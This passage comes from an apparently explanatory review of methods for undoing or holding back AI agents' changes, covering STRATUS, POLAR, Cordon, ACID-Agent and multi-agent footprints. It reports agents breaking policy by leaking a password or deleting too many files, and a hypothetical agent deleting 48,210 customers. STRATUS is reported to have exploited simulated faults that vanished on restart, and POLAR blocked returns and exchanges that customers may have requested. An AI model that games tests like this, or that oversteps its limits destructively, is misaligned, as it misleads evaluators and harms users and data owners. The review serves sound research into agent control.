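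STRATUS relies much less on the model. Before an agent changes part of the cloud system, the software saves that part's current state on a stack. To undo a repair, the software works back through the stack from the newest entry. It also rejects any action that can't be undone, or replaces it with one that can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Undoing failed attempts made the agents considerably more successful. With GPT-4o, they solved 2 of 13 repair problems with one attempt, 3 when they could retry from the state the last attempt had left, and 9 when each failed attempt was undone before the next. Chen, Pan and colleagues suggest that failed repairs make a system progressively harder to fix.

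STRATUS also solved 9 of 18 problems in another benchmark, but in eight problems it took advantage of simulated faults that disappeared after a restart. Real faults often persist after a restart. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for an application's own data and for outside services, which are the main concern for an agent working on a shop's database.

POLAR depends on rules that people write in advance. For each tool that changes something, a person records whether another tool can reverse it exactly, reverse it under certain conditions, offset it at a cost, or do none of these. These levels roughly match the reversible, compensable and irreversible actions described earlier. Before the agent acts, POLAR looks for a sequence of undo steps π, and gives each step u a score φ(u) between 0 and 1. The sequence is only as good as its weakest step:

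φ(π) = min φ(u), over every step u in π

POLAR blocks the action if the result is below 0.80. A sequence with scores of 1 and 0.855 would pass, but a single irreversible step brings the result to 0.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and industry, most clearly for weaker models in the airline tasks. In retail, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which a customer may have requested, and the score for gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

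The airline gains may have come simply from blocking actions. A version of POLAR that accepted only exact reversals blocked nearly every change in the airline tasks and improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The tests never ran the undo steps, so they can't show whether the written rules were correct. Kang and colleagues stress that the task score doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

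### Holding changes back until the end

A system needs fewer compensating actions if most changes don't take effect until the task is complete. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a prototype that works this way:

1. Cordon intercepts each tool call and assigns it to the current task.
2. It applies changes to local files in a separate "shadow" copy. Later commands in the same task see those changes, but nobody else does.
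3. It holds messages and requests to outside services in an outbox.
4. It records which earlier results each change or message was based on.
5. When the task is ready, Cordon checks all of this together. It then either puts the file changes in place and sends the contents of the outbox, or discards both.

The condition for committing a task T is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

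The task must satisfy Cₜ, which combines the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy. The outside effects E must still be in the outbox, and Cordon must be able to reverse the local writes W and deletions D.

For the price change, Cordon would keep the edited price list in the shadow copy and the marketplace request in the outbox. If the check failed, nobody outside the task would have seen either. But Cordon can't make the marketplace accept the request, so if the marketplace refuses the price after Cordon puts the new list in place, somebody still has to compensate for the mismatch.

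The researchers tested Cordon on 45 tasks that each led an ordinary agent to break a policy, for example by leaking a password or deleting too many files. Rules based on existing kinds of defence stopped 14 of the violations, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. In one case, a clean-up command stayed inside a permitted folder, but Cordon counted the files it would delete and found more than the limit allowed.

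The perfect score mainly shows that Cordon works as designed, because the team that built it also built the tasks around the risks it is meant to catch. The rollback tests are more informative. In 15 trials of five prepared failures, Cordon removed every unwanted file change, typically in about 4 milliseconds, and the task could then continue. Git's `restore` command typically left 73 differences, partly because it ignores files that Git doesn't track, and no task could continue afterwards. On ordinary tasks from two standard benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

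### Results that arrive too late

Holding an action also delays its result. Suppose the agent has to create a marketplace listing and then save the listing's number in the shop's database. While the request is in the outbox, the number doesn't exist yet. The developer would have to split the work into two tasks, so the system could no longer commit or undo it as one unit.

Approvals add further delay. When Cordon's test setup approved every risky task, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. A real reviewer might take hours, and by then the data a held command was based on may have changed.

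The same problem limits what Cordon can do for a production database. Like Caper's snapshots, Cordon's shadow copy doesn't cover a database that the agent reaches over a network. If Cordon held an `UPDATE` in the outbox, the agent couldn't inspect the updated rows. A database branch would avoid this, but somebody would still have to repeat the approved changes in production.

Chen, Dong and colleagues limit their guarantees to operations that pass through Cordon and have effects it can observe. Cordon blocks or flags tools it doesn't support. But if a permitted database command sets off a trigger that emails customers, the email never enters Cordon's outbox.

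### Harmful changes that pass the check

A check before the commit helps only if it can recognise the harm. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, give a general definition of what a system would have to check. They write an agent's task as

τ = ⟨r₁, …, rₙ⟩, where rᵢ = (cᵢ, aᵢ, fᵢ)

Each step consists of the model's context, its action, and the feedback it receives. The task may commit only if it meets its required conditions and preserves every "semantic invariant", a rule that must remain true. Otherwise, the system rolls back the task's effects or compensates for them.

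For the price change, the condition could be that all three systems show $25, and an invariant could be that no other price has changed. The definition doesn't include these rules, so somebody has to think of them. If nobody has written down that the auditors need the table `orders_old`, an agent can drop it without breaking any invariant.

STRATUS uses a measurement instead. It gives each state s of the cloud system a severity

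μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

where |A| is the number of alerts, |V| the number of broken service commitments, |L| the number of unhealthy machines, and the w's are weights. A repair commits if severity is no higher afterwards than before. In one example, severity rises from 15 to 22 during an upgrade and ends at 11, so STRATUS keeps the change. If it ended at 30, STRATUS would undo the repair.

Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that a completed repair never leaves the severity higher than it was at the start, assuming that only one agent makes changes at a time and every undo is exact. But severity doesn't measure whether the data is right. If an agent deleted 48,210 customers in the faulty clean-up of test accounts, the deletion could pass a severity check because every machine could stay healthy without any alert going off. STRATUS might still reject the command for lacking an undo, but its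 designers say their rules may miss some destructive actions.

Sun, Wang and Li's system, ACID-Agent, uses a small language model to estimate how well the evidence supports each important decision. If the support is weak, the agent discards that attempt and tries again. On 104 data analysis tasks, ACID-Agent scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code using the same model. With a stronger model, the scores were closer, at 77.4% for ACID-Agent and 74.2% for Claude Code.

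As with STRATUS, discarding failed attempts seems to have helped ACID-Agent. In one group of tasks, its score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts stayed in its files and context. But Sun and colleagues measured the quality of the analysis, not recovery from damage. An evidence-based check can also approve a mistake when it relies on an outdated note.

### Undoing one agent's work but not another's

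Restoring a snapshot is a poor way to undo one task when several agents are working at once, because it erases every agent's changes since the snapshot. Mraz and colleagues propose recording each task's "footprint", everything the task reads and writes in its own context, in the program that coordinates the agents, and in outside systems. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes.

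Suppose one agent raises the shop's prices, another corrects stock counts, and another calculates discounts from the new prices. If the price change is wrong, the footprints show that only the discounts depend on it. The system could then undo the price and discount changes and keep the stock corrections.

Undoing the discounts brings back the problem Korth, Levy and Silberschatz wanted to avoid, in which one reversal forces others. Mraz and colleagues suggest an agent could sometimes recalculate the discounts instead of discarding them. The footprints would also miss a customer who saw the wrong price and bought elsewhere. A complete reversal would also have to include the agents' saved notes, which few memory systems can roll back.

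This part of the proposal has not been implemented. It would require databases, code repositories and outside services to label every change with the task that made it, and to reverse or offset all the changes with a given label. Most outside services were not designed to do this.

Experiments by Mraz and colleagues show why such records could be useful, but they don't test the undo. In one coding task, running agents in parallel in the planned order cut the time by about 40%, but the agents sometimes overwrote each other's work or relied on code that another had removed. After the planning model received the failed plan and added the missing dependencies, the agents completed the task without these errors and still finished 1.23 times as fast as when they worked one at a time.

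### Use outside the laboratory

Sagas are well established in ordinary software. Chang and Geng mention AWS Step Functions and Microsoft's Azure Logic Apps as commercial services that use similar methods, usually for workflows that developers define in advance. Developers can then write and test each compensating action before it is needed. This is much harder when an agent chooses its steps as it goes.

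The results for agents come from prototypes, simulations and benchmarks. Cordon's designers connected their prototype to a commercial agent product for their experiments. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud software, lists only benchmark results for STRATUS. It also describes four other agent systems for cloud operations whose operators report using them in production. One of them, XiHe, assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in 12 months. Another, DualLane, had a 7.1% rate of agent-caused errors after more than a year.

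In each case, the operator that built the agent also reported the results, and nobody has independently reproduced the results. The reported gains are mainly in diagnosing faults and responding to them faster, so they offer little evidence about whether a company can reverse an agent's whole task in production.
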